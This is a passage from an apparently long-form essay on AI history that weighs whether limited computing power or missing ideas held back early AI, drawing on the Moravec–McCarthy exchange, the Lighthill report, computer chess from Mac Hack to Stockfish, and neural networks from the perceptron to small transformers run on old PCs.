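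Moravec also tried to explain why so few people shared his view. He recalled that many early researchers had worried that their machines were too small, but hoped that better mathematics and hardware would soon make up the difference. Computers then improved tenfold every five years, but the results were still sparse. According to Moravec, the field stopped discussing the problem out of wishful thinking, a sense of helplessness, and fear that funders would decide AI was impractical. He also blamed snobbery, because influential researchers wanted to discover the laws of intelligence as physicists discover laws of nature, and looked down on engineering. He gave no evidence for these motives, and McCarthy's reply suggests that at least one leading researcher simply disagreed with him.

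In the same essay, Moravec correctly identified a large shortage of computing power but badly underestimated how long it would last. He priced a computer slightly weaker than the PDP-10 at $1,000, so the million he thought would be enough for human-level performance would cost $1 billion. He expected prices to fall a thousandfold in ten years, bringing the total to $1 million in 1986. In that year, $1 million bought about a hundred Sun-3 workstations, with the combined speed of a few hundred PDP-10s. Moravec had priced bare processor boards with memory, while a Sun-3 was a complete workstation, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

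### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy's *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) fill about a page. He doubted Moravec's conclusions in general, and made three main points about computing power:

- There was no guarantee that current ideas could produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the present processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for.
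- Present computers, if people programmed them well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision.
- The claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known was "simply false".

But McCarthy also conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase that Moravec proposed. This is consistent with the rest of his reply, because a program can be possible on a small machine and still be much easier to find or write on a large one.

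McCarthy also rejected some of Moravec's argument from biology. Moravec had treated animals' nervous systems as evidence that networks of nerve cells have advantages. McCarthy answered that evolution cannot try every possible design, so what animals have is not necessarily what an engineer should build.

McCarthy kept his view of hardware for the rest of his career. In *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier, around the time of his 1976 exchange with Moravec, had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He added that when a computer needs a lot of computation to match a person, its programmers do not understand how to do the task efficiently.

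McCarthy's view also explains why he avoided precise dates. In the 1977 interview in which he asked for 1.7 Einsteins, he said the work would take "five to 500 years". Muehlhauser found the same range in a 1978 article about domestic robots, and in 1981 Minsky quoted a slightly different version, "four to 400 years". Moravec could give a date because he was extending a trend in prices, but nobody can extend a trend to predict when someone will have a new idea. McCarthy's range is too wide to be very informative, since only the arrival of human-level AI within five years could have proved it wrong before the 2470s.

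### A picture that takes 44 hours

McCarthy ended with a practical test. Given enough memory and time, a slow computer produces the same answers as a fast one. So if computer vision lacked only speed, a working program should already exist, and someone should be able to demonstrate it by letting it run long enough.

Using Moravec's figures, McCarthy calculated that fully processing one picture would take a thousand operations at 160 seconds each, for a total of 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. The newer KL-10 was about five times faster and would need 32,000 seconds, or just under nine hours. McCarthy concluded that the brute-force solution to vision "should be demonstrable".

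This is a good test of the brute-force claim, which fails because in 1976 nobody had a program that could identify the objects in an ordinary photograph, even if it ran for two days. Memory would have been tight, but a smaller picture would have been enough for a demonstration and taken less time. Moravec nevertheless repeated the claim word for word in his 1978 version.

The test is much weaker evidence that hardware was not holding back research. It shows whether a finished program exists, but researchers also need computing power to find that program, which usually takes thousands of runs. The table multiplies McCarthy's times for a single picture.

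| Job | PDP-10 (KA) | PDP-10 (KL10) |
|---|---|---|
| One picture | 44 hours | 9 hours |
| Ten seconds of human vision (100 pictures) | 6 months | 5 weeks |
| 1,000 trial runs on one picture | 5 years | 1 year |
| One pass through a million example pictures | 5,000 years | 1,000 years |

Moravec's allowance for skipping unnecessary operations would cut these times to about a sixteenth. Even so, learning from a million pictures would take centuries on the older machine. These figures also assume nobody else is using the computer. A researcher could have confirmed that a known method worked, but could not have developed a method by trial and error or trained one on many examples.

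Later events support parts of both positions. McCarthy was right that the field lacked ideas in 1976, since the methods that worked for vision and language took decades more to develop. But he expected better understanding to reduce the computation needed, and the successful methods used far more. In 2007 he called the poor play of Go programs a "scandalous weakness" and thought the solution was to divide a position into parts, as people do. AlphaGo won in 2016 by combining neural networks trained on an enormous number of games with a search through possible moves.

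Moravec was right that experiments with large amounts of computing would often beat careful design. Albanie (2025), in *Reflections on 2025*, describes this happening to his own work in computer vision. He had spent months at Oxford designing specialised networks by hand, and in early 2021 a simpler system overtook them because its developers had greatly increased its training compute. This is one researcher's experience, and the basic methods already existed by then, so it supports Moravec's advice about how to do research but not his claim that the methods were known in 1976.

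Nobody has confirmed or refuted McCarthy's belief that a computer of the 1970s could be as intelligent as a person. The programs that now come closest to human intelligence would not fit in such a computer's memory. The parameters of the LLaMa model that met Turing's forecast would take up nearly 700,000 times the memory of the PDP-10 Moravec described, and a KL-10 would need about five days to produce one word fragment with that model. A much more efficient program might exist, but people have looked for decades without finding one.

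### Lighthill's combinatorial explosion

Three years before the exchange at Stanford, the British mathematician James Lighthill had argued that faster computers would not help much. The Science Research Council, which funded most British university science, had asked him for an outsider's opinion of AI. According to the overview accompanying the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), the AI group at Edinburgh was pressing for a DEC-10, the computer most American researchers used. The council was therefore deciding whether to pay for hardware as well as research.

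Lighthill singled out the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments. Many AI programs of the time searched through sequences of steps, such as moves in a game or deductions in a proof. If there are *b* choices at each step, there are *b*^*d* sequences of *d* steps. With ten choices, that is 100 sequences of two steps and 10^20 sequences of twenty. Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving, this growth rapidly cancelled out the advantages of more powerful computers.

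A computer that is *S* times faster can search only log *S* / log *b* steps further in the same time.

| Choices at each step | Extra steps from a computer 1,000 times faster | Extra steps from a computer 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 30 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 3 |

Suppose a proof takes twenty steps, with ten choices at each, and a computer checks a million sequences a second. Checking them all would take about three million years. A computer a million times faster would finish in about three years, but it would need about 30 billion years for a proof of thirty steps.

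Better selection helps far more. If a program could safely reject seven of the ten choices at each step, the twenty-step search would fall to 3^20, or about 3.5 billion sequences, which the original slow computer would get through in an hour. Researchers call a rule for selecting choices this way a heuristic, and one such rule made EQP's search for the Robbins proof manageable.

McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill had presented the combinatorial explosion as a recent discovery, when AI researchers had known about it from the beginning and had developed heuristics to reduce it. But he admitted that some people had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics in theorem proving.

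In his review, McCarthy also gave an explanation for failed forecasts that did not involve hardware. He wrote that every so often someone invents a general scheme of intelligent behaviour, such as the General Problem Solver (GPS) of Newell, Shaw and Simon, and believes it will handle any problem once it has the relevant knowledge. He said this belief had led to published predictions with dates, which researchers might have met if the scheme had been as general as its inventors thought.

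Lighthill's mathematics is correct, but it applies only to problems that require an exponential search. The work in Moravec's vision calculation grows in proportion to the number of pixels, so a computer a million times faster finishes a million times sooner. Lighthill extended his argument to perception anyway. He blamed the combinatorial explosion when programs failed to learn more than a tiny spoken vocabulary, and he thought handwriting recognition was "completely out of reach". Recognition of handwriting and of larger spoken vocabularies became practical from the 1990s, with programs that learned from large numbers of examples. These programs adjust their parameters a little at a time, so they never have to try every combination.

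Lighthill was more accurate about general-purpose systems. He reported a common view that nobody in the twentieth century would build a general system able to learn from a large body of knowledge, and nobody did. He also conceded that limited computer power was one reason robots worked only with chessboards or toy blocks. The most admired program of the period, by Terry Winograd at MIT, let a user discuss a table of blocks in ordinary English, and Lighthill noted that a large computer was only just powerful enough for a slow conversation.

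### Dreyfus and unwritten skills

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the methods themselves in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND. He argued that AI researchers had mistaken easy early successes for the start of steady progress. Their programs applied explicit rules to separate facts. People, he argued, often see what matters in a situation without checking the alternatives one by one, and they cope with ambiguity by using background awareness they can't fully put into words. If he was right, a faster computer running the same kind of program would still lack these abilities.

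Few AI researchers answered Dreyfus in any detail, and some misrepresented him. In a 2007 article, McCarthy summarised him as saying that AI is impossible. But Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's 1965 report and found that when Dreyfus called something impossible for a digital computer, he generally meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time. Muehlhauser judged the criticism largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, though he had fifty years of hindsight.

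Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules would not capture skills like recognising a face or following a conversation. Ordinary digital computers later acquired these skills by learning from examples, so the obstacle was the method, not the type of machine. Dreyfus did not foresee how much hardware this learning would require.

### Programs that lacked knowledge

By the early 1970s, many researchers thought that their programs mainly lacked knowledge. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, written for the American military's research agency, listed "packaged collections of knowledge about many different kinds of things" among the laboratory's long-range goals. Lighthill, though hostile to much of the field, also concluded that programs succeeded only when their programmers built in a lot of detailed knowledge of the subject. His best example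 was Dendral, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements.

The expert systems that followed supported this view within narrow subjects. McCarthy's 2007 article describes MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood better than medical students or practising doctors when used within its limits. It had information about bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but none about patients, hospitals or death. By 1986 a program called R1, which configured customers' orders at DEC, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

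Even these programs depended on cheaper computers. Muehlhauser quotes a 1984 *Fortune* article in which Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank argued that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that had become practical as computing power got cheaper. If they were right, expensive hardware delayed the use of knowledge-based programs, even though the programs worked because of the knowledge in them.

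The belief that knowledge was scarce also affected which problems people chose. The researchers who, in Hanson's account, had avoided vision and speech blamed slow progress in their own subjects on the huge number of facts that somebody still had to write down. Their experience was poor evidence about hardware, because they had deliberately picked problems they expected small computers to handle. Moravec told Hanson that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought, because most human skill is unconscious.

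Programs did turn out to need an enormous amount of knowledge, but they did not get it in the way researchers had expected. In his review of Lighthill, McCarthy wrote that most AI researchers thought they had to make more progress on representing knowledge before machines could make substantial progress in acquiring it for themselves. Language models instead acquired much of their knowledge by training on text, without anyone first designing a format for the facts. This training required far more computing than any laboratory of the 1970s could have bought.

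## What does computer chess show about hardware and ideas?

Chess is the best-measured case in the early history of AI. Simon's forecast about it had a date and a result anyone could check, and programs have played rated human opponents since the 1960s. Chess programmers also had far faster machines than other AI researchers, because companies lent them supercomputers and engineers built special hardware for the game. Their results give some idea of how much faster hardware might have helped the rest of the field.

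People and programs can share one rating scale, called Elo. Only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated *x* points above an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−*x*/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, puts the usual threshold for a master at 2,200 and for a grandmaster at 2,500. Kasparov's highest rating was 2,851.

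### How a program chooses a move

A chess program tries each legal move, then each possible reply, and so on to some depth, measured in half-moves (one move by one player). At the end of each line of moves, an evaluation function gives the position a score. It adds up the values of the pieces (a pawn counts 1, a rook about 5, a queen about 9) and adjusts for factors such as king safety. The program then works backwards, assuming that it will pick the highest score on its turns and that the opponent will pick the lowest. Shannon outlined this design in 1949, and Deep Blue still followed it.

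A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves. With 35, a search of 12 half-moves has to score 35^12, or about 3.4 × 10^18 positions, which is the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described. Alpha-beta pruning skips most of these positions and still gives the same result as the full search. If the program has found a move that keeps the game level, and the next move it tries loses the queen to an obvious reply, it can reject that move without looking at the opponent's other replies. When the program looks at good moves first, each extra half-move multiplies the work by only about 6, so 12 half-moves take 6^12, or about 2.2 billion positions. At 200 million positions per second, the search takes 11 seconds with pruning and about 540 years without it.

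With a multiplier of 6, a ten-million-fold gain in speed therefore buys log 10^7 / log 6, or

7 / 0.778 ≈ 9 half-moves.

Later programs also search unpromising moves less deeply. This occasionally makes them miss something, but Regan reports that the multiplier falls below 2. With a multiplier of 2, the same gain in speed lets a program search 23 half-moves deeper.

Another idea was to continue the search past its normal depth whenever a player can still capture something, so that the program doesn't stop halfway through an exchange of pieces. *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) cites an early measurement in which a program with this feature matched one that searched four half-moves deeper without it. The feature multiplies the number of positions the program must search by two to four, while searching four half-moves deeper multiplies it by about a thousand. The feature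 therefore helped the program about as much as a computer several hundred times faster would have.

### From the IBM 704 to Deep Thought

Alex Bernstein's 1957 program for the IBM 704 could play a full game at a novice level. It considered seven plausible moves at each turn and looked four half-moves ahead, examining 2,800 positions in about eight minutes. In 1967, the deadline for Simon's forecast, Richard Greenblatt's Mac Hack at MIT became the first program to enter a human tournament. It lost four games and drew one.

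The International Master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, when Chess 4.7, from Northwestern University, scored 1.5 points out of 6 against him. Hsu nevertheless credits its predecessor, Chess 4.5, with showing that fast hardware might be a better approach than imitating human thought.

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories then built Belle, a machine with special circuits for chess, which reached master level in the early 1980s. Hsu, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, wanted to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. His team's Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a regulation game in 1988, and IBM hired several of its builders.

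| Program | Year | Positions per second | Rating | Extra half-moves from speed since 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Hack | 1967 | about 10 | about 1,500 | – |
| Belle | 1983 | about 160,000 | about 2,200 | 5.4 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | about 700,000 | about 2,550 | 6.2 |
| Deep Blue | 1997 | 200 million | about 2,875 | 9.4 |

The last column assumes a multiplier of 6. It doesn't give the programs' actual depths, because Mac Hack skipped most moves and Belle considered all of them. On these figures, each extra half-move came with a gain of about 145 points, though the later programs also had better evaluation functions.

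Thompson measured the effect of search depth alone by playing copies of Belle against each other at different depths. Each extra half-move added about 200 rating points, but the gain shrank beyond a depth of seven.

In 1990 researchers disagreed about whether searching deeper would be enough to beat the world champion. In one paper, Hans Berliner and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon concluded from their experiments that programs would also need more chess knowledge to do so in the foreseeable future. In another, Hsu's team predicted that a program searching 14 or 15 half-moves ahead would reach a rating of 3,400. Murray Campbell, who later worked on Deep Blue, co-wrote both papers. Regan judges that Deep Blue ended up between the two predictions.

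### Deep Blue

Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, counts 480 of them, though secondary accounts of the hardware differ. The chips were attached to an IBM supercomputer with 30 general-purpose processors. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. The whole machine had a theoretical maximum of about a billion positions per second and a sustained speed of 200 million.

In a search of 12 half-moves, one processor handled the first four, all 30 processors the next four, and the chips the last four. Each stage multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand. The machine also followed forcing lines, such as series of checks, about 40 half-moves deep.

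Hsu estimates that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what a chip did for one position. Deep Blue therefore did the work of about

200 million × 40,000 = 8 × 10^12 instructions per second,

or 8 million MIPS. That is about 16,000 times the 500 MIPS that Moravec gives for a typical AI program in 1998. IBM's figure of 11.38 billion flops covers only the general-purpose processors.

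Deep Blue needed chess knowledge as well as speed. An earlier version was level with Kasparov after four games in 1996, but he found its weaknesses and won the last two. For the 1997 rematch, Hsu's team prioritized chess knowledge over speed. They put as much of this knowledge as possible on a new chip, with adjustable weights so that they could correct the machine's play between games.

In early 1997, a hardware bug accidentally provided a test of that knowledge. It slowed a single test chip to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed, so the chip searched about as many positions per second as the fastest commercial program on a PC. The chip still won all ten games it played against two leading PC programs. Hsu concludes with about 95% confidence that it was at least 200 rating points stronger. Since search speeds were similar, the difference must have come mainly from better evaluation. But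 the PC could not have run the same evaluation at that speed, so this advantage also depended on hardware.

### How much was hardware and how much was software?

Estimates of hardware's share of the progress in computer chess range from about 30% to 88%, depending on the method. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the highest estimate, based on ratings and computing power for programs from 1957 to 2019. Computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings, and a tenfold increase in it was associated with 242 more rating points, close to the 200 that Deep Blue's designers had assumed. But this is a correlation, and software improved over the same decades as hardware, so some of the gains attributed to hardware may have come from software.

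*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that the best programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades. Grace estimated that hardware accounted for about half of this gain, but warned that the evidence was very noisy. An earlier book by Levy and Monty Newborn had attributed all of the improvement from 1978 to 1989 to deeper search on faster machines. Grace considered this implausible because it would mean that software made almost no progress in eleven years.

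Experiments can separate the effects of hardware and software by keeping one of them fixed. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish, a leading free program. A good home computer became about eight times faster in that period. Giving the old version eight times as much computing raised its rating by 189 points. The total gap between the versions was 379 points on a list that includes many programs, and 631 when Stockfish versions played only each other. Hardware therefore explains 50% of the improvement by the first measure and 30% by the second. The old version needed 32 times as much computing to match the new one, so better software contributed more than better hardware over those eight years. Hippke tested only fast games of 30 seconds or less.

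Silver (2014, *Komodo 8*) ran a test after hearing a grandmaster say that chess programs had stopped improving. A new program on a smartphone played a 2006 program on a desktop computer that was about 50 times faster, and the new program won 5–1. The match had only six games, and the article appeared on the site of a company that sells the winning program, but the result agrees with Hippke's.

There may be no single correct way to divide the credit for chess progress between hardware and ideas. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, points out that programmers design software for the machines of their day. A new program might need only a hundredth of an old computer's power to beat an old program, while the old program might need ten thousand times a new computer's power to catch up. Some software progress consists of learning to use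 faster hardware, and this kind of progress has little value on a slow machine.

### Today's software on old computers

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how early a modern chess program could have beaten Kasparov. He played Stockfish 8, released in 2016, against slower versions of itself and older programs, limiting how many positions each could search. He estimated that Stockfish would have matched Kasparov's rating on a 100 MHz home computer sold in 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat him.

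Hippke revised the date to 1997 in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using Stockfish speeds that people had measured on old computers. Even on that date, a PC could have done the work of Deep Blue's 480 special chips.

His figures suggest an earlier date if Stockfish gets three minutes per move, about the pace of a championship game. Stockfish needs to search roughly 83,000 positions per move to reach a rating of 2,850. A 33 MHz PC from 1989 searches about 1,000 positions per second, or 180,000 in three minutes. Any date from 1989 to 1997 is therefore defensible. Ratings from games between programs may not match human ratings exactly, and the oldest computers had much less memory than Stockfish normally uses.

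The same figures allow a rough estimate for computers from before 1989. The 1989 PC ran at about 10 MIPS, so Stockfish needs about 10,000 instructions per position. The first three rows use this number, and the others use measured speeds.

| Computer | Year | Positions in three minutes | Approximate rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-6 (Mac Hack's computer) | 1964 | 3,000 | below 1,900 |
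| Control Data 6600 | 1964 | 54,000 | 2,750 |
| Cray-1 | 1976 | 2.7 million | 3,250 |
| 33 MHz PC | 1989 | 180,000 | 3,000 |
| 75 MHz PC | 1995 | 1.1 million | 3,200 |

### How far off was Simon?

No computer running the software of 1967 was close to meeting Simon's forecast. Mac Hack was about 1,200 rating points below the best human players. At 242 points for every tenfold increase in computing, closing that gap would take a machine about 100,000 times faster. That estimate is probably too low, because the 242 points include some gains from software. Deep Blue, which closed the gap, searched about 20 million times as many positions per second as Mac Hack. If computers doubled in speed every two years, a 100,000-fold increase would take 33 years and a 20-million-fold increase would take 49. Closing the gap took 30 years, with the help of special chips and better programs.

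Better software could have closed much of the gap, but only on the largest machines. On the PDP-6, even Stockfish would have played much worse than a master. On the Control Data 6600, the fastest computer in the world in 1967 at about 3 MIPS, Stockfish might have come close to the champion. That estimate is uncertain, because at such low speeds a program that runs three times slower loses about 300 rating points. Stockfish would also have had to fit into about a megabyte of memory. By 1976, a Cray-1 would have been more than fast enough. So Simon's date was not obviously impossible on the hardware of the time, provided that someone had written a program as efficient as one from 2016.

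However, nobody in 1967 could have developed such a program, partly because they lacked the computers. According to Regan, programmers now set the weights in their evaluation functions by massive testing, and Hippke describes developers playing thousands of fast games to check each change. A thousand one-minute games take about 17 hours on a recent home computer and would take about 50 years on a Control Data 6600. So some of the software progress in chess also came from cheap hardware.

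### What winning at chess left out

Deep Blue's victory did not prove that it was the stronger player. The match lasted only six games, and when Regan rated both sides by the quality of their moves, Kasparov's rating was 2,585, far below his usual level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives 2006 as the year the top program's rating passed the top human's. By that stricter standard, Simon was 39 years early. The software then improved so much that supercomputers became unnecessary. HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009* reports that the company's program, running on a phone, scored 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament with grandmasters.

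Kasparov considered about three positions per second, according to the American Physical Society. Deep Blue needed tens of millions of times as many to play at a similar level, so it did not reproduce whatever lets a person pick out the few moves worth considering. Its design was also useless for almost anything other than chess. The move-generating circuit was an 8-by-8 grid with one cell for each square of the board, and the evaluation circuits recognised features such as pinned pieces and trapped rooks. Winning turned out not to require the general principles of thought that early researchers had hoped to find through chess.

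Even Go, another board game, was still too hard for computers. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. Go also has no simple measure of who is ahead, like the count of pieces in chess, so searching deeply is not enough to tell which positions are good. In 1999 Hsu thought Go might remain well beyond computers for the near future. AlphaGo later used neural networks to evaluate positions and to search far more selectively than Deep Blue had.

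## Would modern learning methods have worked on older machines?

The neural networks in AlphaGo came from a line of research about as old as computer chess. MIT FutureTech argues that many of the essential ideas existed by the 1960s but weren't practical until computers became faster. If that is right, the history of neural networks is some of the best evidence for the hardware explanation. Testing this argument requires working out what each idea needed and whether the computers of its time could have provided it.

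### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has an adjustable number, its weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight on that connection, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. In the early networks that Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, describe, the function gave +1 if the total was above zero and −1 if it was below. For a unit with two inputs,

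output = sign(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₀).

On a graph of the two inputs, the weights define a straight line, and the unit answers +1 on one side of it. A single unit can represent only 14 of the 16 possible rules for turning two yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer. It can't learn "the inputs are the same" or "the inputs are different", because no straight line separates the yes cases from the no cases. A network with several layers can represent all 16, but someone has to know how to train it.

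With one layer, training is simple. If the output is wrong, the program shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. With several layers, nobody knows what the units in the middle should have produced. Backpropagation solves this problem by working backwards from the output, using calculus to find how much each weight contributed to the error *E*. The program then changes every weight by a small step *η*:

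*w* ← *w* − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*.

The method needs units whose output changes smoothly, because a unit that jumps from −1 to +1 has no usable gradient to show which way to adjust its weights.

Passing an example forward through a network takes about 2 FLOP per weight, and the backward pass takes about 4. Language models handle text in word fragments known as tokens, so training one takes about

6 × parameters × tokens

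FLOP. Image networks need more than this, because they reuse each weight at many positions in the picture.

### Shannon's imitation English

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated English as a sequence of symbols that a reader can partly predict. *Series of Approximations to English* reproduces the samples Shannon constructed from 26 letters and a space. When every symbol was equally likely, the result was gibberish. When each letter depended on the one before, the sample began "ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE ST BE", which is still nonsense but looks more like English. Shannon also measured the average surprise per symbol in bits, and developers still use this measure to score such predictions. Guessing blindly among 27 symbols averages log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits per symbol, and a better predictor averages fewer.

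The principle of predicting text existed in 1948, as MIT FutureTech says, but there was not yet a way to do it well. Shannon's method uses a table of how often each sequence of symbols occurs. For sequences of three symbols, the table has 27^3, or about 20,000, entries. For ten symbols it has about 2 × 10^14, and most of those sequences never occur in any collection of text. Faster computers would have allowed tables for longer sequences, but not long enough to keep track of a sentence. That required a method that could treat similar contexts alike, such as a neural network.

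### The perceptron and the claims of 1958

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the first widely known neural network, the perceptron, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes the machine, which filled a room and had 400 light sensors, and quotes a *New York Times* headline of 13 July 1958, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Days earlier, the *Times* had reported that the US Navy, which paid for the work, expected the machine to eventually walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

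Rosenblatt's own claims were nearly as bold. Rosenblatt (1958) said in his laboratory's magazine that a machine would soon exist that could recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". He wrote that a perceptron could, in principle, read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands. He expected automatic translation of speech to come one stage later, and suggested that a perceptron might one day travel on spacecraft and describe what it found.

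The results behind these claims were about telling squares from circles. Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with two sets of 100 units, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would be right 92% of the time on shapes it had seen and 85% on new ones. His team simulated perceptrons on an IBM 704 and found that the main predictions held.

Rosenblatt wrote that the cost of a unit had to fall to a few hundredths of that of conventional components, and he expected no practical applications in the immediate future. But cheaper units would not have been enough, because the connections from the sensors were random and fixed, and only one layer of the machine learned. Rosenblatt discussed deeper networks by 1962, according to MIT FutureTech, but had no good way to train them.

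### Backpropagation

In 1960 Widrow and his student Ted Hoff published a similar learning rule at Stanford. Widrow's group applied networks to speech recognition and weather forecasting, then tried and failed to find a rule for training several layers. The group moved to signal processing, where its methods became useful in modems and telephone lines, and returned to neural networks about twenty years later. Widrow and Lehr attribute the move to the lack of a training rule, not to slow machines.

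Paul Werbos developed backpropagation for neural networks in 1971 and published it in a 1974 doctoral thesis that almost nobody noticed. David Parker rediscovered it in 1982. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams found it again soon afterwards and made it widely known. The underlying mathematics was much older, and engineers had been using it in control theory since the 1960s.

Hardware alone does not easily explain when backpropagation caught on. AI laboratories had machines of roughly 1 to 2 MIPS both when Werbos published and when Rumelhart and colleagues did. Researchers in 1986 more often had a machine to themselves, which helped, but the main change was that people knew the method. Interest then grew quickly, and a meeting on neural networks in San Diego drew almost 2,000 people in the summer of 1987.

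By 1990 computer speed had become a limit on neural networks. Researchers simulated their networks on serial computers, which carry out one step at a time, and Widrow and Lehr wrote that "speed limitations keep such networks relatively small". They listed successful networks with fewer than 150 units that controlled simulated vehicles, generated speech and detected undersea mines. MIT FutureTech quotes their remark about speed as evidence that hardware was the constraint. But Widrow and Lehr also warned that even machines with the processing power of a brain "will do little to help us solve problems" unless people learned to use that power effectively.

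### From Elman's sentences to large language models

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a neural network to predict the next word of a sentence. It was a recurrent network, meaning that it received a copy of its own previous internal state along with each new word, so earlier words could affect its prediction. It had about 32,000 weights, and its training text was some 27,000 words of artificial sentences with a vocabulary of 29 words. Six passes through the text took about

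6 × 32,000 × 164,000 ≈ 3 × 10^10 FLOP.

The trained network had separated nouns from verbs and living things from objects, although nobody had given it these categories. Meanwhile IBM was building Candide, which translated between French and English using statistics from the records of the Canadian parliament. These records were one of the few large digital bodies of text available in both languages.

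AlexNet, the Toronto network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, combined backpropagation with other methods that were also years old. It had about 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs for five or six days, using two graphics cards. Its error rate was 15.3%, more than ten percentage points below the runner-up's. GPT-3, released by OpenAI in 2020, used the newer transformer design. It had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

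The last column of this table assumes that one instruction performs one FLOP, which flatters the old computer.

| Network | Year | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Time at 1 MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reader, Bell Laboratories | 1989 | 9,760 | 6 × 10^10 | 18 hours |
| Elman's word predictor | 1990 | 32,000 | 3 × 10^10 | 9 hours |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 60 million | 5 × 10^17 | 16,000 years |
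| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 3 × 10^23 | 10 billion years |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 4 × 10^25 | 1.2 trillion years |

A laboratory in the mid-1970s could have trained the first two networks if anyone there had known how, but no laboratory then could have trained the other three.

### A digit reader from 1989, repeated in 2022

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Training took three days on a Sun-4 workstation. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy repeated the experiment on a laptop in 2022, and training finished in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster. The original images no longer seem to exist, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same size, 16 by 16 pixels.

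Karpathy then added methods that researchers had developed or adopted since 1989. These methods included a different measure of error, a new rule for adjusting weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. He also trained the network on copies of the images shifted by a pixel. Separately, he tried more images.

| Methods | Training images | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
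|---|---|---|
| 1989, original result | 7,291 | 102 |
| 1989, repeated in 2022 | 7,291 | 82 |
| Modern | 7,291 | 32 |
| 1989, repeated in 2022 | 50,000 | 54 |
| Modern | 50,000 | 24 |

Better methods therefore removed about 60% of the errors without a larger network or any new images. They needed almost four times as much training, which a researcher in 1989 could have done on the Sun-4 in nearly 12 days.

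Extra images helped too, but they required more computation than their number suggests. Karpathy ran 100 passes over the larger collection, which meant showing the network an image 5 million times, compared with about 168,000 times in the original experiment. The Sun-4 would have needed about three months to do this.

After these gains, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements and concluded that going much further would require a bigger network and a bigger computer. He also built a tiny transformer with about the same number of parameters and operations as the 1989 network, but it couldn't match the old design. Some of the most important recent inventions apparently would not have helped at the scale of 1989.

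Much older machines could have trained the original network. A KL10 from 1975 would have needed between about three days and two and a half weeks. The range is wide because the Sun-4's speed is uncertain, with ratings from 1.9 to 10 MIPS. An IBM 704 might have done it in between a few months and two years, with the images on magnetic tape. Hardware therefore explains little of the delay in reading single digits between 1975 and 1989. It does help explain why nobody found the right design earlier, because finding it takes many training runs. LeCun (2019) wrote in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software tools had greatly influenced progress in neural networks.

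### Small language models on old computers

Several hobbyists and companies have recently run transformers on old machines. Yeo (2025) adapted a short program by Karpathy to run under DOS, the operating system of early PCs. Karpathy had also trained the models it runs, which write children's stories.

| Computer | Tokens per second, 260,000 parameters | 15 million | 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
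| 66 MHz 486 PC, early 1990s | 2.1 | – | – |
| 200 MHz Pentium laptop, 1996 | 15 | 0.43 | – |
| 667 MHz Pentium III PC, 2001 | 80 | 2.4 | – |
| 1.7 GHz Pentium M laptop, 2004 | 332 | 12 | 1.7 |

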